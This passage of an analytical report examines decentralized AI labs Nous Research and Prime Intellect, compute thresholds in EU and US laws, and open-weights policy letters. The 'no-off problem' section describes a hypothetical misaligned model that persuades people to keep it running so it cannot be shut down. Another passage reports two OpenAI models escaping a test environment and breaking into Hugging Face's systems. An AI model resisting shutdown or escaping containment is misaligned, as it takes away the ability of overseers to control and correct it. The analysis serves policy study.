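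The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and it tested their knowledge with written questions. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise scientific facts but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Cyberattacks could be particularly hard to prevent this way, because finding a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it.

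The labs would also have trouble using this method on their current models. Developers have to filter the data before pre-training, and the labs mostly start from models that other companies have pre-trained. Hermes 4 was built on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and Hermes 4.3 on ByteDance's Seed-OSS. The labs could choose filtered models when other companies offer them. A lab that pre-trains its own model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1, could filter the data itself. Prime Intellect already has a small connection to this research, since O'Brien and colleagues thank the company for helping with hardware problems during their pre-training experiments.

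Nous may object to filtering training data on principle, since its 2024 essay called knowledge a virtue and warned that a society that licenses or criminalizes it will decline. But filtering one model's training data doesn't remove anything from libraries or search engines. If dangerous information is as easy to find elsewhere as Nous says, lawful users would lose little if a model lacked it.

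## Compute thresholds and training spread across many sites

So far, each developer decides whether to filter and test. A government that wants to require these precautions must decide which developers they apply to. Most laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. The threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to examine their models.

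Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why regulators chose computation over data or algorithms. People can copy an algorithm in seconds, but a large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, according to Kryś and colleagues. Governments can also restrict who buys advanced chips. Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used can estimate the number of operations, which roughly indicates how capable the model is.

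### The current thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is fixed, but the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Ansari cites researchers who want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

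Three American states already use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 places some duties on every developer above that threshold and heavier ones on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted the same two thresholds, according to summaries by two law firms, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Nous Research and Prime Intellect raised $90 million and $130 million respectively in 2026, so either company is very unlikely to have $500 million in annual revenue.

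New York's original law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs. Lawmakers later removed that clause, so a small distilled model is now outside the law unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

These lines are still debated. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) includes which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53.

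### How large the labs' training runs are

The rule of thumb behind METAGENE-1's computing cost also works for the labs' language models:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly 1/170 of the EU threshold and 1/1,700 of the American one.

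The same formula applies to Nous's further training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on about 60 billion tokens, which produced Hermes 4 405B. It also applies to Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous announced in 2025 and planned to pre-train on 20 trillion tokens over its Psyche network.

INTELLECT-3's training compute is easier to estimate from the hardware, because reinforcement learning involves generating text as well as learning from it. Each of the 512 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so two months at full speed would total 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips never run at full speed for that long, so the estimate below assumes they averaged 10 to 40 percent of full speed.

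| Training run | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 1/170 |
| Hermes 4 405B, Nous's training only | 405 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1/70 |
| INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect's training only | 512 chips for two months | 0.3 to 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/40 to 1/10 |
| Consilience, as planned | 40 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | About half |
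| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Nearly four times |

None of the labs' own runs in the table reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the labs could afford one that does. It would take about 7 million hours on an H100 chip running at 40 percent of full speed, which would cost $14 million to $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would cost ten times as much, more than Prime Intellect raised in 2026.

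### Modifying someone else's model

Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold, and Nous built Hermes 4 on it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with a developer's duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A third of Llama's total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly ninety times what Nous used.

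The rule protects thousands of people who make small changes to open models, but computation is a poor measure of how much a change matters for safety. Nous used about 0.4 percent as much computation as Meta, yet its assistant refuses far less often than the one Meta trained from the same base model.

INTELLECT-3 is a closer case. Its base model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion of them per token. Z.ai trained it on roughly 23 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, in the middle of the range estimated for Prime Intellect's own training, so Prime Intellect's legal status could depend on how fully it used its chips. The difference would probably matter little in practice, because the combined total is far below 10²⁵ FLOP and only the lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models would apply.

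Illinois adds the compute used for material modifications to that of the original training run, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer there cannot stay under the compute threshold by treating each stage of a model's training as a separate run.

### Weisser's case against regulating computing power

Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that trying to regulate computing power is both "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous". He gave three main reasons.

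He argued that computing moves to wherever the rules are loosest. He said that data centers were booming in Malaysia and Singapore partly because regulation there was light, and he expected AI to move as Bitcoin mining had. After China banned mining, much of it moved to the United States, and some went to places with cheap energy, such as Iceland and parts of Africa.

The Bitcoin example is a good argument against expecting one country to limit the world's total computing. It is less relevant to compute thresholds, because the laws that set them do not depend only on where training happens. The AI Act covers models that a company offers in the EU, wherever it trained them. New York's law covers models that are developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company that trains in Malaysia can escape these laws only by giving up customers in the EU and New York. The laws are harder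 to enforce against a developer that openly releases its weights from abroad and sells nothing, because it has no customers to lose.

Weisser also said that well-intentioned developers follow rules while bad actors ignore them. This is true of any law, but a bad actor training a large model needs suppliers who have a lot to lose. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. A criminal group can ignore a reporting rule, but it would have trouble getting that many chips if chipmakers and cloud companies had to verify who their customers are. Weisser's argument is much stronger for small models, which need few chips, but compute thresholds already exempt them.

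His remaining reason was that decentralized training had removed the point of control. But spreading a run across many sites does not change the number of operations, so a law that counts operations would treat INTELLECT-1, which needed about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the same whether it ran in one building or thirty. Decentralization does make it harder for officials to detect a run, identify who is responsible and stop it.

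Some rules did depend on computers being close together. President Biden's 2023 executive order had a separate test for large clusters, whose machines had to be connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 communicated at 4 gigabits per second at most, so a network like theirs would not have counted as one cluster, however large it grew. Weisser's objection was a fair criticism of that definition, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

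The revenue test could have a similar problem. It is easy to apply to Anthropic, but a network with thousands of owners and no company in charge might have no single party whose revenue a state could measure.

### What officials could still detect and stop

Kryś and colleagues take the threat to oversight seriously. If someone splits a training run across computers rented from many providers, each provider sees only part of the run and may not recognize it. Officials could probably detect some of these runs if cloud companies shared information, but Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. In a May 2026 study, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, also examined distributed training as a challenge to compute limits.

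Stopping a model could also become harder. Running an open model at scale still takes expensive chips in data centers, where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network, in which participants' computers coordinate directly with one another, might have no place where a government could do so.

Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, and the results partly support Weisser. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. In one set of tests, software that examined power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the software is less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training runs. The EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that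 developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

Devices inside chips could count operations more reliably, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Buterin's proposed emergency slowdown would face a similar wait because it relies on locks in new chips. In the meantime, the few companies that now dominate advanced chipmaking could lose their lead, which would make it harder for governments to get such devices into every chip.

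Weisser is therefore right that governments cannot currently verify much. That is a reason to build better checks, or to avoid relying on a treaty that nobody can verify, but it does not show that computing power has stopped mattering. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new training methods let people connect their chips more loosely but do not reduce the number of chips they need. They expect export controls on advanced chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future, and suggest that governments could also consider a chip's memory and the networking equipment inside each machine. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the best chips.

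### How far decentralized training lags behind

Companies that train across the internet also have far fewer chips than the leaders. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released four months before INTELLECT-1, took about 630 times as much computation to train. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about five times as much as INTELLECT-1. If the computation used to train leading models doubles every six months, a factor of 630 is a lag of four to five years.

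The lag is in computation rather than ability, because developers in 2024 could get much more from each operation than OpenAI could in 2020. It also reflects only one run. Consilience, as Nous planned it, would use 80 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which is about a twentieth of the American threshold.

Progress since then is difficult to measure because the labs have changed how they work. In April 2025, as Prime Intellect began training INTELLECT-2, Clark predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by that December. INTELLECT-3, released that November, was slightly larger than he predicted, but Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster. Outside volunteers did contribute to INTELLECT-2, but Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether decentralized training was the cause.

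Newer methods try to reduce the memory each contributor needs. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divided a small model into blocks so that each computer could train just one. On cross-entropy, another score for how badly a model predicts text, the assembled model scored 1.36, close to the 1.32 of a model they trained in the ordinary way. But they trained the assembled model on a single machine, and a test over the public internet scored a worse 1.81. In simulations, results became much worse when fewer than about 60 percent of the computers' updates arrived on time. Toth and Oprisa work for a company developing the method, and they call the result "limited but concrete".

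Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized AI stays well behind and society develops good enough defenses. For now, the gap weakens Weisser's argument that decentralized training makes compute thresholds pointless, because decentralized runs have not come near those thresholds. It also weakens the case for treating these labs as an urgent danger.

### The "no-off problem"

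In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), a founder of the decentralized lab Pluralis, gives one of the clearest accounts of what could go wrong if decentralized training networks catch up. The paper describes the kind of network Pluralis wants to build, in which contributors earn a share of a model and nobody can extract a full copy.

Long thinks payment could attract far more computing power than any company owns. He notes that Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly seventy times as much as 350,000 H100s running at full power. Volunteers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, reached only a small fraction of the computing power of that many H100s. So money can bring together a huge amount of hardware, but most Bitcoin miners use chips that cannot do anything else, and they can work almost independently,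 while computers that train a model together have to keep exchanging results.

If Long is right about the scale, shutting down a dangerous model would be very difficult. A few people can cut the power to a company's data center, but a decentralized model keeps running as long as enough of the network stays online. Long describes a misaligned model that has become good at influencing people and could persuade more of them to contribute computers. To shut it down, the existing contributors would all have to withdraw at about the same time, even though the model might be earning them a lot of money, and newcomers would have to refuse to join. He calls this the most significant long-term risk of his approach.

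He also sees that better security could make the problem worse. If a network checks contributions only occasionally, outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by paying to join and contributing bad work. Perfect checks would prevent this, and the only option left might be to physically disrupt communications. Prime Intellect's checks on the volunteers who helped train INTELLECT-2 were much more limited, and the company controlled the central machines, but the checks were also meant to keep saboteurs out. A lab that improves such checks while giving up central control would therefore remove ways to stop a run.

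Long still concludes that decentralization reduces risk overall. His network would make its training data and methods public, so people could look for hidden flaws. Developers would have less reason to race if they could all own part of the best model. A criminal could not secretly remove the safeguards, because nobody could extract the weights and changes would need the agreement of many participants.

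That last safeguard is an advantage over open weights, if it works. Long does not explain how to make weights impossible to extract and leaves the technical details to later work. He also does not weigh these benefits against the harm from a model that nobody can turn off. Publishing the training data would help people notice a problem, but they would still need a way to act on it. A vote among owners might be too slow, and Long accepts that those with more computing power would have more influence.

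His better argument is that the governments of a few large countries make the rules for leading models, although most of the people who use those models live elsewhere and never chose those governments. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, and broader international agreements might address it while keeping the off switch.

### When leading models fall below the threshold

Compute thresholds can also miss models that advance the frontier, however many sites a developer uses. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs set limits based on pretraining loss,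 a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training.

The compute total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification described in backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong discussion. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's largest models exceed 10²⁶. If so, the company is still a frontier developer under the state laws, but many of its models do not count as frontier models.

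Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which let developers train a more capable model with the same computation. Post-training also affects capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149.

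These figures support Weisser's doubts about thresholds, but not the reason he gave. Anthropic is a single company that officials have no trouble finding. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Many of its models fall below the American threshold because lawmakers chose a number that better algorithms have made outdated. Lawmakers could lower the number or add other tests, but neither change would help much against a network that officials could not find.

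The two problems could eventually combine. Davidson and colleagues use figures suggesting that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029, slightly less than Nous planned for Consilience. A decentralized network could then match some of the leading models of 2026, although the leading models of 2029 would be more capable. How much that matters depends on whether society has prepared for models of that level by then. Lowering the threshold each year would keep such models covered, but it would also cover more and more small developers.

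According to Radar Digital, Anthropic wants to rely less on any single number. It wants developers to measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research, with independent evaluators who can see the labs' internal work. This might suit Nous and Prime Intellect less well than the thresholds Weisser dislikes. Both labs are below 10²⁵ FLOP in their own training, so they can ignore most of the duties that apply above it. A rule based on capabilities would require someone to test their models for dangerous abilities, however little compute they used.

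## Positions on laws, bills and open letters

Leaders of Nous Research and Prime Intellect have publicly opposed licenses for AI developers, the EU's AI Act and restrictions on open weights. A duty to test models would be milder than most of what they have opposed, and some of their objections apply to a testing duty much better than others.

### California's SB 1047 and the attack on licensing

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a biological attack with mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

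Fenwick's legal analysis, *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, identifies two requirements in the California bill that could have caused serious trouble for open models. Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely, and they had to protect it against unsafe changes after training. A developer can't shut down a model completely once strangers have copies of the weights. Legislators largely solved that problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to training runs and copies that the developer controlled. The requirement to prevent unsafe changes was harder to fix because further training easily removes an open model's safeguards.

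Nous Research published its essay against AI regulation around this time, but did not name SB 1047 or any other bill. It wrote that regulators were beginning to "mandate licenses to build AI technologies", and asked what the world would look like if people needed a license to do math. Some people had proposed licenses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who suggested one for the most capable models when he testified to the US Senate in 2023. But SB 1047 did not require a license, and although it counted the operations a developer performed, it did not restrict the kind of mathematics anyone could use.

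An earlier draft of SB 1047 came closer to what Nous feared. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that he supported the bill at first, turned against it when one version seemed to give too much power to a panel of about five appointees, and thought it was reasonable again after legislators cut that part. Nous's question about which politician should control AI licensing is a good objection to a powerful panel, but it has little force against a rule that companies must publish a safety plan.

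Nous also noted that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had spent more than two years trying to define open-source AI. Nous argued that if technologists could not define it yet, it was too early for "bureaucrats to regulate it". The initiative published a definition that October. A law can require tests for dangerous abilities without defining open source. Lawmakers need a definition mainly when they want to exempt open-source developers, so the lack of one was a bigger problem for developers such as Nous than for supporters of regulation.

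The bill would not have covered Nous's models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which Nous used for its largest Hermes models, took less than half of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train. The risk to Nous was indirect, because Meta might have decided not to publish a larger Llama that the bill did cover. In 2025, California adopted a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers disclose their safety protocols and, like the earlier bill, does not require a license.

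### Weisser's verdict on the EU AI Act

In early 2025, Labenz asked Weisser which policies people had come to regret. Weisser named the EU's AI Act and "the California act", presumably SB 1047. He predicted that the AI Act would be remembered as one of the worst ideas for Europe. He said it had improved nothing for anyone and made things worse for small AI startups. He nevertheless believed the regulators he knew had the best intentions.

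It was too early to judge most of the law. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. A law can drive people away before it applies, and Weisser gave some evidence of this when he said that he and Hagemann, who are both from Europe, had left Europe partly because of its reputation for overregulation. But he exaggerated when he said that Europe's AI community was now dead, because the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs were still releasing open models.

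Weisser said that some of the biggest funders of AI policy work regretted their donations, but he did not name them, so nobody can check this. He described a narrower regret among supporters of California's SB 1047, who he said thought they should have sought a national law instead of a state one. People with that regret may want more regulation than the bill offered.

Weisser said that closed models should face stricter regulation than open ones. The AI Act already does this to a limited extent by excusing developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Prime Intellect, which publishes its weights and training methods, could benefit from that exemption.

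Weisser condemned the law as a whole, which makes it hard to tell what changes would satisfy him. He could have made a stronger objection to its rules for the most powerful models. Their developers must track and report serious incidents, which is hard to do for a model that other people run privately.

### The ATOM Project

Weisser later supported a more constructive proposal, the ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* (August 2025), which calls for "American Truly Open Models" and lists him among its notable signatories. It warns that the United States had lost its lead in open models within about a year. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3 performed better than any open Chinese model, but by August 2025 Chinese organizations had made all ten top open models on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. More than 40 percent of the new language models each month on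 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50 percent to 15 percent.

The ATOM Project calls for several American labs to train open models, each with at least 10,000 of the best chips. It also argues that dividing the money among smaller, widely spread projects would not produce leading models, because no single project would have enough computing power in one place. Weisser, a founder of Prime Intellect, signed it, which is awkward because only a few months earlier he had emphasized how much computing power was available in thousands of smaller data centers and people's homes.

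The recommended size is also far beyond what his company could afford. Ten thousand chips is about 20 times the number Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3. Renting them for a year at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $175 million to $263 million, more than the company raised in 2026. Weisser may not agree with every sentence of the appeal, but his signature is consistent with the company's decision to train INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster.

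The appeal is mainly about money and chips, so someone who wants strict safety rules could also support it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also signed. Weisser told Labenz in the interview that he feared a few states and companies would control superintelligence, while the ATOM Project worries that China will overtake the United States. Publishing American models would help with both, since people everywhere could download them.

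### The July 2026 letter on open weights

Both labs' support for open models became more urgent when US officials considered restricting Chinese ones. Lambert and Xu (June 2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that Washington might ban open-source AI, on purpose or by accident. They argued that using China to justify a ban would backfire, because other countries would still want open models and would get them from China.

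The following month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Lawfare reported that one independent index ranked it the third-best model in the world and another ranked it second, although Moonshot acknowledged that it still trailed the strongest closed models. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the announcement rattled investors and that policymakers talked about cracking down on Chinese AI. Lawfare also repeated a claim that leading American labs or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open weights, but this is weak evidence because it came from a single anonymous source.

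A rule against American companies using Chinese models would have affected both labs directly, since INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 both started from Chinese models.

Nvidia and Microsoft led the response, an open letter dated July 24. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, but neither Nous Research nor Prime Intellect was among them. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August, the much longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Nous Research, Prime Intellect and EleutherAI, but not Pluralis.

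On economic grounds, the letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their data. On security, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on only a few of them creates "single points of failure", and that people defending computer systems need models as capable as those the attackers use.

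Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, because the model may refuse to look for security holes that someone wants to fix. It discusses an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Defenders need AI that will examine an attack. A closed lab could meet some of that need by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, though they would then depend on the lab's permission in an emergency.

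Unlike Nous's 2024 essay, the letter also acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In 2024 Nous had written that describing open-source software as inherently dangerous "couldn't be further from the truth". By signing the letter, the company publicly accepted that open models have risks of their own, even if it still thinks the benefits are greater.

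The signatories ask for three things:

1. More computing power for startups and researchers.
2. Public investment in shared datasets, software and methods for evaluating models.
3. No "premature restrictions" on open models that would reduce competition or drive innovation abroad.

The last request is hard to assess because the letter does not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. The signatories speak favorably of evaluations and of protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a dangerous result in a laboratory test counts as a demonstrated harm, they could support restrictions before anyone gets hurt. If they mean harm that has already happened, the standard works for scams and many software flaws, but restrictions would come too late for a model that can help someone start a pandemic.

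The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. It calls distillation a common and useful technique and warns against sweeping restrictions. It says unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but should be handled through specific legal and commercial rules.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also said a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do little for safety, because it would apply to legitimate American businesses, and terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be among them.

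Amodei agreed with the letter on more points than its signatories might have expected:

| Issue | The open-weights letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Distillation | A normal technique, with targeted rules for unlawful copying | Targeted rules, including a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Safety tests | Supports evaluation but does not ask for a legal requirement | Mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |
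| Chips | More computing power for American startups and researchers | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China |

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger would be much the same whether or not that government published the model's weights. Nous and Weisser also fear governments with too much power, but they mean every government, including the American one.

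Amodei disagreed more directly about defense, objecting to what he took to be the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. That reading somewhat overstates the letter, which says openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But his biology example is a good one, because defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case.

He proposes testing models for biological, cyber and alignment risks before release, and using the results to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He would exempt less capable models from startups and universities, which would probably include everything Nous and Prime Intellect had released by then. Evaluators would still have to choose a margin of safety for the open models that need testing.

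Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. There is some truth in that. If Chinese companies had fewer chips and could not distill American models on a large scale, they would probably release weaker open models, and the American labs that build on them would have worse starting points. But mandatory testing is a separate proposal. A government could require it without restricting chips or distillation, and anyone could still download an open model that passed.

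### Pacing the Frontier

The day after Anthropic's statement, AI company employees published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories, who include Amodei, ask the US government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" that would make deliberate pacing possible. They recognize that no company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

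The letter asks for research on how to verify and enforce a slowdown, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Quesnelle's belief that nobody can stop AI is a poor reason to oppose the letter, because this research would help show whether he is right. Weisser's fear of world government is more relevant, since governments could misuse the resulting tools.

Some signatories share that fear. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories and their comments on July 28 in *Pacing the Frontier*. Luke Drago, of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power, but he signed because he thought a pause designed during a crisis would probably be a bad one. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if rules apply only to public models, companies might keep their most advanced systems private, where only a few people could use them and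 no outsiders could examine them. Weisser and Nous could make the same argument, and it is a good reason for any slowdown to cover what companies develop internally as well as what they release.

No one from Nous Research or Prime Intellect was among the 1,134 people on that list. Their absence is weak evidence of the labs' views, because the organizers sought employees of frontier AI companies, and all but 18 of the signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. One of the 18 was Gonçalo Paulo, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* reports that employees of Hugging Face and Mistral also signed.

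Those three organizations had all signed the open-weights letter, as had OpenAI and Google. So people can work for an organization that defends open models and still want the option of slowing down. In a response quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to develop pacing tools with the US government, other labs and "the open-source community". Nous and Prime Intellect could help, because they know which kinds of decentralized training work and which would be hardest to detect.

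### What rules the labs would accept

In its 2024 essay, Nous argues at length that licensing is dangerous but does not propose a rule it would support. Its remarks about transparency suggest that it might welcome a requirement for closed labs to let outsiders inspect their models. Weisser has explicitly asked for such access, and he calls for stricter regulation of closed models because outsiders lack it.

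Weisser's rule that closed models should face stricter regulation makes sense for some dangers but not for others. A closed lab can use a powerful model internally for months without telling anyone, perhaps even to gain power for its executives, so a government has good reason to require inspections and reports. Anyone can inspect an open model's weights after release, but the developer has only one chance to test the model before losing control of it. A sensible law might therefore require more inspection of closed labs and also more careful testing before an open release, which Weisser's rule overlooks.

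Weisser does think testing is worthwhile. When Labenz asked what a responsible developer should do, Weisser called the closed labs' efforts "very reasonable". He mentioned their red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and their goal of publishing models that people cannot easily misuse. His own company has not reported comparable tests for its main language models.

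Weisser did not say whether a law should require such testing. Labenz had just described the final version of SB 1047 as little more than a requirement to write a safety plan, publish it and accept some scrutiny. Weisser replied by talking about defensive technology, the labs' voluntary efforts and users' responsibility for misuse, but did not say what was wrong with those three requirements.

Judging by their statements, the labs' leaders could probably accept outside inspection of closed labs, liability for people who deploy AI, and penalties for misuse. By signing the July letter, both companies also supported public funding and specific rules against unlawful copying. The main unanswered question is whether they would accept a law that could stop them from publishing a model that failed a safety test. Their current models would probably pass or be exempt, so agreeing to the principle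 now would have little effect on them.

### Workable compromises

Open-source developers have already persuaded lawmakers to change rules that did not suit them. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) gives an example unrelated to AI, a 2025 California law that required operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range on to apps. That is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but many versions of Linux are maintained by volunteers and have no central accounts. Developers also feared that the law would make them responsible merely for writing code that someone else put into an operating system.

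Legislators revised the measure so that it covers complete consumer products instead of individual components and exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a license that lets people copy, share and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that lawmakers should base each organization's duties on what it knows and controls. He distinguishes this from exempting everything open.

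His principle would have improved SB 1047. A developer who has published weights cannot monitor every user or prevent every harmful modification, so a law should not require that. But before release, the developer fully controls the model and can learn a lot about what it can do. Requiring tests at that stage fits the principle well, even for a small company, if it can afford them.

Copying California's license exemption into an AI safety law would be a mistake, because a company could avoid testing its most dangerous model by letting everyone copy and modify it. The exemption is much safer for age checks, since a missing age signal on Linux does not put millions of lives at risk. Slater points out that winning such changes takes legal and technical expertise. Nous and Prime Intellect can now afford to hire people to propose precise amendments, which would probably achieve more than denouncing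 regulation in general.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a trade with the closed labs. Those labs want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

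This would give Nous and Prime Intellect a steadier supply of American models to build on, so they could plan ahead and rely less on China. The closed labs would also no longer be able to decide entirely on their own whether the public gets any of their technology.

Nous might still dislike letting the biggest AI companies coordinate, since that could strengthen the group it most wants to weaken. The proposal's success would also depend on the evaluators. If they lowered their standards to stay on schedule, dangerous models would reach the public. If they were too cautious, the closed labs would get their antitrust protection and release very little. The proposal could reduce both problems by ending protection for any lab that withholds models that have passed, and by letting evaluators delay a release without penalizing the lab.

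## The charge of self-interest

Most of the rules that Nous Research and Prime Intellect oppose would cost them money, so a skeptic may reasonably suspect that commercial interests shape their leaders' views on catastrophic risk. Those interests explain some of the views much better than others.

### The money

Prime Intellect and Nous Research both got their first funding from cryptocurrency investors. Distributed Global co-led the first round at each company, according to Rowe (for Prime Intellect) and CypherHunter's *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million* (for Nous). The crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan also invested in both.

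| Date | Company | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Nous Research | $5.2 million | Distributed Global, OSS Capital | — |
| April 2024 | Prime Intellect | $5.5 million | Distributed Global, CoinFund | — |
| February 2025 | Prime Intellect | $15 million | Founders Fund | — |
| April 2025 | Nous Research | $50 million | Paradigm | $1 billion (tokens) |
| July 2026 | Prime Intellect | $130 million | Radical Ventures | $1 billion |
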